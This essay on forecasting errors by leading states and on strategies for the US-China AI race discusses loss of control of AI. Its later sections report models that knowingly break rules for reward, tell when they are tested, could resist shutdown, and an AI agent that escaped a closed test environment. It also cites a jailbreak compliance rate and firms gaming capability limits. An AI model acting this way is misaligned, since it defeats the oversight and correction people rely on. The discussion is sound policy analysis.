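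The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted five waves of worry about American decline between the late 1950s and the late 1980s. He thought the warnings did some good because they led Americans to fix the problems described. If he was right, some of the forecasts did not come true partly because people acted on them.

Forecasters have also underestimated American power, as the scholars who predicted a quick end to unipolarity did. The direction of the error may depend on the latest big event. Americans expected their advantages to last after the victories of 1945 and 1991, and expected to lose them after Sputnik and the 1973 oil crisis. This pattern is loose and drawn from a few famous cases, and historians remember bad forecasts better than good ones. For example, few people write about how American officials correctly announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks before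 it happened.

Friedman suggests a cause that could lead states either to overestimate or to underestimate their position. The officials in his survey were especially prone to believe false statements. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, an error of 33 points, while statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points. An official may therefore be too quick to accept that "the enemy has hundreds of missiles" or that "the war will be short". On this evidence, leading states tend to be too certain more than too optimistic.

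### Proposed causes

Political scientists have looked for the causes of misjudgement in the strongest state's position. Nuno Monteiro and Robert Jervis stressed that a sole superpower has no equal to restrain it. A serious mistake soon harms a state that faces a strong enemy, but the United States after 1991 could fight a long, badly planned war without endangering itself. Monteiro counted thirteen years of American war in the first twenty-two after the Cold War, a much higher rate than in earlier periods. This shows the country had more freedom to act, but not that its leaders had worse judgement. American leaders also misjudged their position in the 1950s, when they faced a nuclear-armed rival and imagined a missile gap in its favour.

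The evidence that feedback improves judgement is stronger. American judgements about nuclear proliferation got better over the decades, and in one of Friedman's experiments two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. People can evidently learn to be less sure of themselves, but someone has to show them their errors, and most national security agencies do not collect the data needed to do that.

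Success can also mislead leading states. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Unipolar America*, Patrick Porter argues that easy victories in Iraq in 1991, Bosnia in 1995, and Kosovo and East Timor in 1999 persuaded both American parties that force worked. Paul Wolfowitz's change of position is some evidence for this. As one of Cheney's deputies in 1991, he said the Gulf War was not "a blank check to go around the world using force". By 2003 he was a leading advocate of invading Iraq. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 came in between, and fear changed the minds of many people whom earlier successes had not persuaded. Porter accepts that fear played a part.

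Some estimates of a rival's strength or intentions suit the interests of the people who make them. According to Gordin, the newly independent Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it late. Each could find data to support its view. Air Force officers also gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers around 1960. Business groups that wanted access to the Chinese market ran what the head of the US Chamber of Commerce called a "nonstop lobbying blitz" for China's entry into the WTO. Interests can lead to confidence or alarm, but they seem to explain the views of a particular office better than views that nearly everyone shared. Groves, for example, had no obvious stake in a Soviet bomb taking twenty years.

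Porter thinks that dominance itself changes how a state's leaders see the world, whatever its culture. His examples are Achaemenid Persia and Ming China. The Persian king Xerxes had the sea whipped when a storm wrecked his bridges to Europe in 480 BC. Ming officials accepted the Manchu leader Nurhaci's displays of loyalty and gave him the title of dragon-tiger general, and his successors later took over the empire. Porter compares the officials' mistake to the hope that China would become a "responsible stakeholder", as an American official put it in 2005.

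The Ming case is a good match for engagement, since in both a dominant power took a growing state's cooperation as acceptance of its place. But both empires Porter chose ended badly. To show that dominance breeds hubris, he would also need to examine dominant states that judged their position well, and compare dominant states with weaker ones. Friedman's survey is mild evidence against Porter's claim, because both American officials and officials from small allied countries were overconfident. However, Friedman asked them more about facts and events than about their own countries' power.

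### How far behind was China in AI?

American AI policy since 2022 lets us check the same habits against more recent forecasts. When Jake Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible" in September 2022, he did not say how large the existing lead was, so we can't judge whether he had estimated it accurately. Others soon gave estimates. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese language models were two or three years behind. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said the gap was about two years. That May Eric Schmidt said it was two or three, "which in my world is an eternity". Estimates fell after DeepSeek's success, and in November 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that China was "nanoseconds behind".

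| Date of claim | Who | China's lag | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Two or three years | Chinese models roughly matched that year's best, GPT-4, in about a year |
| April 2024 | Tsai | About two years | Matched that spring's best models by December 2024 |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Two or three years | Matched that month's best models by December 2024 |
| November 2025 | Huang | "Nanoseconds" | Still several months behind throughout 2026 |

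Schmidt's error is the easiest to measure. If China had been two or three years behind in May 2024, it would have matched the American models of that month in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek's V3 came close to them after about seven months, so Schmidt's estimate was too long by a factor of three to five, as Groves's longest estimate had been. These few well-known remarks are not a fair sample, and the comparison between models depends on which tests one uses.

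The people who said China was two or three years behind in AI may also have been right at the time, since the best Chinese models in mid-2023 resembled American ones from 2020 or 2021. But they or their readers were wrong if they took this to mean that China would need two or three years to catch up. A follower that knows what to build can cover two years of the leader's progress in much less time, as the Soviets had shown with the bomb. "Behind" is also vague, as "having the bomb" was, because in AI it can refer to models, chips or the use of AI in the economy.

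Feedback on a rival's progress is much better now than it was in the 1940s, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish. In December 2024 Schmidt said he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in six months in a way he called "remarkable". He had corrected his estimate within about seven months, whereas the CIA kept mid-1953 as its best guess for the first Soviet bomb until after the Soviet test. Insiders have also made better estimates than Groves did, as Amodei's from January 2025 shows.

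Analysts get much less feedback on their estimates of China's chipmaking ability, which makes these estimates more like the uranium ones. In December 2024 Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, said that the ban on selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines would leave it 10 to 15 years behind. A year later Reuters reported that a secret Chinese project had built a working prototype of such a machine with help from former ASML engineers, though it had not yet made usable chips. The government aimed to make them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. Fouquet could still be right, since a prototype is far from factory production. But analysts who assume that export controls are working should look for evidence that they are not, which the CIA failed to do with the calcium from Bitterfeld.

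American experience may also be misleading. American companies took the lead in AI by training larger models on more chips, and American policy has focused on denying chips to China. DeepSeek followed closely with fewer chips, so officials in 2022 seem to have expected too much from export controls too soon.

Companies' interests plainly affect what they say about the AI race, and many of those interests now favour alarm. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the race, when Nvidia wanted permission to sell China better chips. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", while asking for protection from state laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted work. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, cites the small lead in arguing for tighter controls. Any of these companies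 may be right about China, but a government that gets much of its information from them should still ask what each wants, as it might have asked what the Air Force wanted when it estimated the number of Soviet missiles.

China's presence also makes this contest unlike the years after 1991, because a rival a few months behind soon exposes false claims about whose models are better. But this competition does not test the larger belief that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. Aschenbrenner's claim that such a lead would overcome nuclear deterrents is as confident as anything Groves said. No benchmark can test that claim, and a government might learn it was wrong only after acting on it.

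## Strategies for AI judged against the record

Governments, companies and scholars mostly recommend one of five strategies for advanced AI. A country can race to a decisive lead. A coalition of democracies can hold a lead and share its benefits with countries that join. Rival powers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. The United States can practise restraint by tolerating strong Chinese AI and avoiding conflicts over it. Developers can agree to limit how capable their models become. The case for each strategy depends on assumptions about how long a lead lasts, how rivals react and what the leader can do with it.

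| Strategy | Durability | Balancing | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to a decisive lead | The lead lasts until the leader has weapons that nobody can resist | Rivals cannot copy, sabotage or attack in time | The leader can make a nuclear power accept its terms |
| Coalition that shares benefits | The lead lasts for years, because the coalition controls the best chips | Shared benefits attract most states and isolate the rest | Isolated rivals eventually take the same bargain |
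| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals stop any lead before it becomes decisive | Rivals notice dangerous projects and interfere without starting a war | Threats of sabotage make governments hold back |
| Restraint | Several powers will have strong AI whatever the United States does | A less aggressive United States provokes less resistance | The United States does not need to compel anyone, because nuclear weapons protect it |
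| Agreed limits | Leaders can slow down without losing too much ground | Rivals accept the limits or stay behind | Outsiders can check that developers comply |

### The case against a race on its own terms

A strategy of racing depends on all three beliefs in its row, and the record supports none of them well. The measured American lead in models was three to seven months in 2026, while the weapons for disarming a nuclear power would take years to build. China answered recent American chip rules within days. American superiority never made North Korea disarm, and China is far stronger. Automated research might still make a lead of months equivalent to years of progress.

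Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs behind an AI race make the race self-defeating. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, an American project to build it threatens China's survival, and the Chinese government knows it. China could steal the research, which would cancel the American lead. If American security prevented the theft, China would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

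They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this dilemma. China might fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, which is hard when satellites can photograph the buildings and spies can track electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side could pause for safety.

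The United States would still have to control the system it built. A decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, which would leave researchers less time to learn to control the system than slower progress would. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system able to defeat every army.

Finally, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States could destroy its democracy by winning a race meant to protect it. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A project built quickly and in secret would also escape public scrutiny.

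Katzke and Futerman's argument about war does not account for governments learning over time. China might underrate superintelligence today and take it seriously in two years, so an American government could sensibly try to get far ahead before then. But American officials and companies have spent years announcing that they are in a race, which makes it harder to surprise China. Theft also need not erase a lead completely. A rival that copies each advance some months late is still behind but not desperate, which is roughly China's position now. Katzke and Futerman themselves point out that their argument does not apply to someone who wants an ordinary technological lead.

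Some supporters of a race say that it is unavoidable because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected value of restraint is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. On these numbers, even poor inspections would give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

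But the 0 is hard to reconcile with their premise that a state at its rival's mercy has suffered the worst possible outcome. The next table keeps mutual restraint at 10 and changes the other values.

| Holding back alone | Both race | Racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 percent |
| −50 | 1 | 2 | 86 percent |
| −50 | −40 | 2 | 56 percent |
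| −50 | −40 | 12 | No level is enough |

If being left behind is a catastrophe, a government needs very good evidence of its rival's restraint before it holds back, though weaker evidence is enough if a mutual race is also a catastrophe. The government in the bottom row values winning alone above mutual restraint, so it races even when it is certain its rival won't. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends heavily on the dangers of loss of control and concentrated power, which are the reasons to think that winning alone is worth less than 10.

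### A danger with no counterpart after 1991

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) also name three dangers of a race, but they divide them differently: the United States could lose, it could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

After 1991 the United States had no race to lose because its only equal, the Soviet Union, had just collapsed. The danger of war is more familiar, although AI adds to it. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear state might let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the most advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

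The American record after 1991 has no counterpart to losing control of an AI system. American leaders misjudged Iraq, but their weapons had no goals of their own. Developers train an AI system by rewarding what it does, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system might behave well in training and differently afterwards. A system can also reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a very capable one could resist its owners without being hostile to them.

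Rendall and colleagues cite current models that knowingly break rules to earn a reward and can often tell when someone is testing them. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI would not necessarily escape control. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger of extinction was large or that there was none.

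The danger of losing control of a superintelligence limits what the years after 1991 can teach about AI. A country could win the race, keep its lead, deter every rival and still be worse off, because the AI would hold the superior power. The United States also survived its mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq because it remained the strongest power and could change its policy, which might not be possible after losing control of a superintelligence.

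Katzke and Futerman show how even a careful government could decide to build superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and they regard that outcome as just as bad as losing control. They will then build their own and accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. An agreement would change their decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

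People who favour a lead answer that it gives time for safety work. Aschenbrenner, as Rendall and colleagues quote him, wants the United States to have a lead large enough to "cash in" part of it on safety. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without careful testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also points to the practices of Chinese companies. As of 2025, only three of China's top thirteen AI laboratories had published any safety test results. In American government tests using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

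Anthropic competes with these companies, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much about China, which would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then submit. Washington would also have to care about safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. The safety promises in the White House accord of September 2026 somewhat weaken that objection.

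Whether a lead adds time for safety work also depends on how the leader gets it. A leader willing to use up its whole lead can do safety work until its rival reaches dangerous AI. Suppose the United States would get there in 36 months and China in 42. American researchers would then have 42 months for safety work. If the United States instead speeds up and gets there in 24 months, and China, copying what it can, follows in 32, the lead grows from six months to eight, but the time for safety work falls from 42 months to 32.

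Aschenbrenner could answer that the last months are the most valuable, because researchers could then study the dangerous system itself and use advanced AI to help them. But in this example, each of those months would have to be worth more than six ordinary ones for the faster course to be better. The argument about time is therefore a good reason to protect models from theft and limit Chinese access to chips, but a poor reason to go faster.

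### Ikenberry on rules and leadership

A leading state might also try to keep its position by giving up some freedom. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winner of a great war can dominate other states, go home, or build institutions whose rules also limit its own conduct. Weaker states accept the rules because they fear both domination and abandonment. The leader accepts limits while it is strongest and gets an order that may still suit it when it is weaker. Institutions last because governments and companies organise themselves around them, which makes them harder to leave each year. Ikenberry thought democracies could make more believable promises to follow the rules, because foreigners can see how they make decisions and try to influence those decisions.

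The settlement after 1945 is his main example. The United States helped set up the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and a system of trade rules, and it joined NATO in 1949. Its share of world output fell as Europe and Japan recovered, but its allies did not turn against it. France left NATO's military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance.

This example has two problems. The Soviet army was in the middle of Germany, which gave Western Europe a reason to accept American leadership under almost any rules. The rules also did not bind the United States very tightly. It had a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, the basis of the monetary system, without consulting the allies, and the alliance survived.

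The end of the Soviet Union was a better test. NATO grew afterward, though it should have broken up if only fear had held it together, and Kenneth Waltz had written in 1993 that its years were numbered. The United States also accepted stronger trade rules in 1995, when the World Trade Organization opened with judges who could rule against any member. They ruled against American steel tariffs in November 2003, and President Bush dropped the tariffs the next month, when the European Union was about to retaliate.

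In the same years, American governments dropped other commitments. The United States withdrew from its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval in 2003, and left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. It also refused to approve new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals panel, which stopped working in December 2019. Most allies stayed anyway. The countries that armed against the United States were China and Russia, although both belonged to many of the same institutions.

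Ikenberry's theory describes America's allies better than its rivals. He expected China to find the American order easy to join and hard to overturn, and China has joined most of it. But membership also helped China grow rich, so the order's rules probably shortened the American lead over China while prolonging American leadership of the allies.

For a leading state's promises about AI to be reliable, other states must be able to punish it for breaking them, or at least to leave the arrangement. President George W. Bush complied with the WTO's steel ruling because Europe could retaliate. A country with a decisive advantage would face no such threat, so other states could rely only on its goodwill. This is the weakness in Aschenbrenner's proposal to guarantee China against interference once the United States has won.

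The United States made a similar offer in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections and controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. China would have more reason to refuse, because it would be asked to trust a United States with a far greater advantage than a few atomic bombs.

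### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The "entente" that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is closer to Ikenberry's bargain. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supplies, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (Amodei, quoted in Katzke and Futerman). It would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

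The coalition is better placed to keep a lasting lead than the United States alone, because the chip industry's hardest-to-replace companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan as well as America. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Even so, Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind.

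Few allies resisted American primacy, which also supports the expectation that most would join. Anthropic describes a cycle in which a strong lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, and more partners strengthen the lead. But Amodei said much more about what members would receive than about how they could restrain the strongest one. The Biden administration's short-lived chip limits had already shown European governments what a lack of such restraint could mean. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects more angrily that Amodei would hand this power to an American government that has just invaded one country and is trying to starve another.

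The evidence is much worse for the idea that rivals will eventually accept the deal. In the 1990s and 2000s, Russia joined the leading industrial democracies in the G8 and got a joint council with NATO, and China joined the World Trade Organization. Both took the benefits, but neither permanently accepted second place. Germany and Japan did accept American leadership, but only after total defeat and occupation.

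Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The programme won the United States friends, but some of them used the knowledge it spread for other purposes. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. A company that sells AI over the internet can at least cut off a customer, which Canada could not do with a reactor already built in India.

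The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He expects the developers to lose control of the technology before the coalition can use it. His objection applies to any plan that depends on building superintelligence quickly, even if the winners intend to share it generously.

### Doing without a decisive lead

Of these strategies, deterrence by sabotage depends least on a lasting lead. There is good evidence that rivals can spy on AI companies, but hardly any that they would interfere in time and without starting a war. The strategy would, however, bind both sides, because each would agree to leave its data centres open to attack.

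The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which has been cited as a model for AI, kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles and lasted thirty years. The United States withdrew once it was so much stronger than Russia that it saw little reason to stay vulnerable. A similar agreement on data centres would probably hold while the American and Chinese positions were close. It would be in most danger if one side pulled far ahead, which is also when it would matter most.

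In the CSIS essay, Lonergan and Jensen describe a strategy of restraint based on the belief that the United States is already safe. The strategy would put domestic investment in computing, energy and data ahead of military commitments abroad. It would also include less punitive economic policies towards China and partnerships with the countries that supply chips and minerals. Machines would replace many soldiers, allowing a smaller defence budget. Lonergan and Jensen note that companies are already paying for much of the AI build-out, with Amazon, Google and Meta investing a total of about $257 billion in 2025.

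Much of the record supports the case for restraint. The United States did badly in the wars it chose to fight after 2001. Milder American chip rules might have provoked fewer Chinese export restrictions. It is less likely that restraint would have kept China from arming, since its military spending grew steadily with its economy.

The strategy's main weakness is its reliance on nuclear deterrence. If superintelligence could disable nuclear forces, the United States might find out too late to respond. Fearon's arguments suggest that superintelligence could not do this, so the risk seems small, but nobody can test that conclusion in advance.

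Critics also say that restraint hands the advantage to an authoritarian state. Anthropic argues that dictatorships have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and that AI could remove this need. It also notes that its Mythos Preview model could find and combine software flaws on its own, and that China would have had such a tool first if a Chinese company had built it. American nuclear weapons would not protect Uyghurs or the computer systems of American hospitals. These dangers are a better objection to Chinese dominance than the claim that China would conquer the United States.

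But it does not quite fit the CSIS essay, which still supports American leadership in AI and favours lighter regulation so that US companies can grow. Under this approach, Washington would hold back abroad while companies went as fast as they could at home. That might reduce the danger of war, but it would do nothing about loss of control. The essay mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about a catastrophic AI arms race but does not explain how restraint would prevent one.

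### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

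In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. OpenAI has since seen more of the danger. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still presents competition as useful because it drives progress and prevents one group from gaining too much power, but it also argues for limiting AI's abilities relative to people's.

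The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would be a minimum. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, told readers that perplexity was a much better guide than computing power used, because companies are getting more out of the same chips.

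Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. He agrees that nobody should allow AI to improve itself without human oversight. But he thinks perplexity is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He also thinks companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

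Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this loophole. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that gains that now take a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34.

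If American companies slowed to 52 percent of their present speed and Chinese companies did not slow, a six-month lead would be gone in about a year. Chinese companies copy a good deal from American ones, so they would probably slow too, but nobody knows by how much. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. Limits that only American companies accept could therefore last for a while, but not for the years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

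Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Two proposals offer partial answers. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would track how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company uses its computing power.

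Katzke and Futerman were more optimistic about checking what states are doing. They thought a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, because it would need enormous data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. That looks less true now, because OpenAI, which sells AI to the public, already has agents doing research, and the same chips can serve either purpose. Inspectors would have to examine the work as well as the buildings, and governments may refuse to show a rival that much.

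Of the five strategies, agreed limits come closest to Ikenberry's idea of a leader that binds itself, though the limits proposed so far would bind companies, not states. Leading powers have accepted limits before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to restrict their battleships, and Britain gave up its claim to have the largest fleet. The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, but the navies turned to building large cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. They had to negotiate again in 1930 to limit cruisers, and Japan left the system at the end of 1936. A limit on perplexity would be harder to verify than one on battleships, which were easy to count from a distance, because a company measures perplexity on its own computers with text it chooses.
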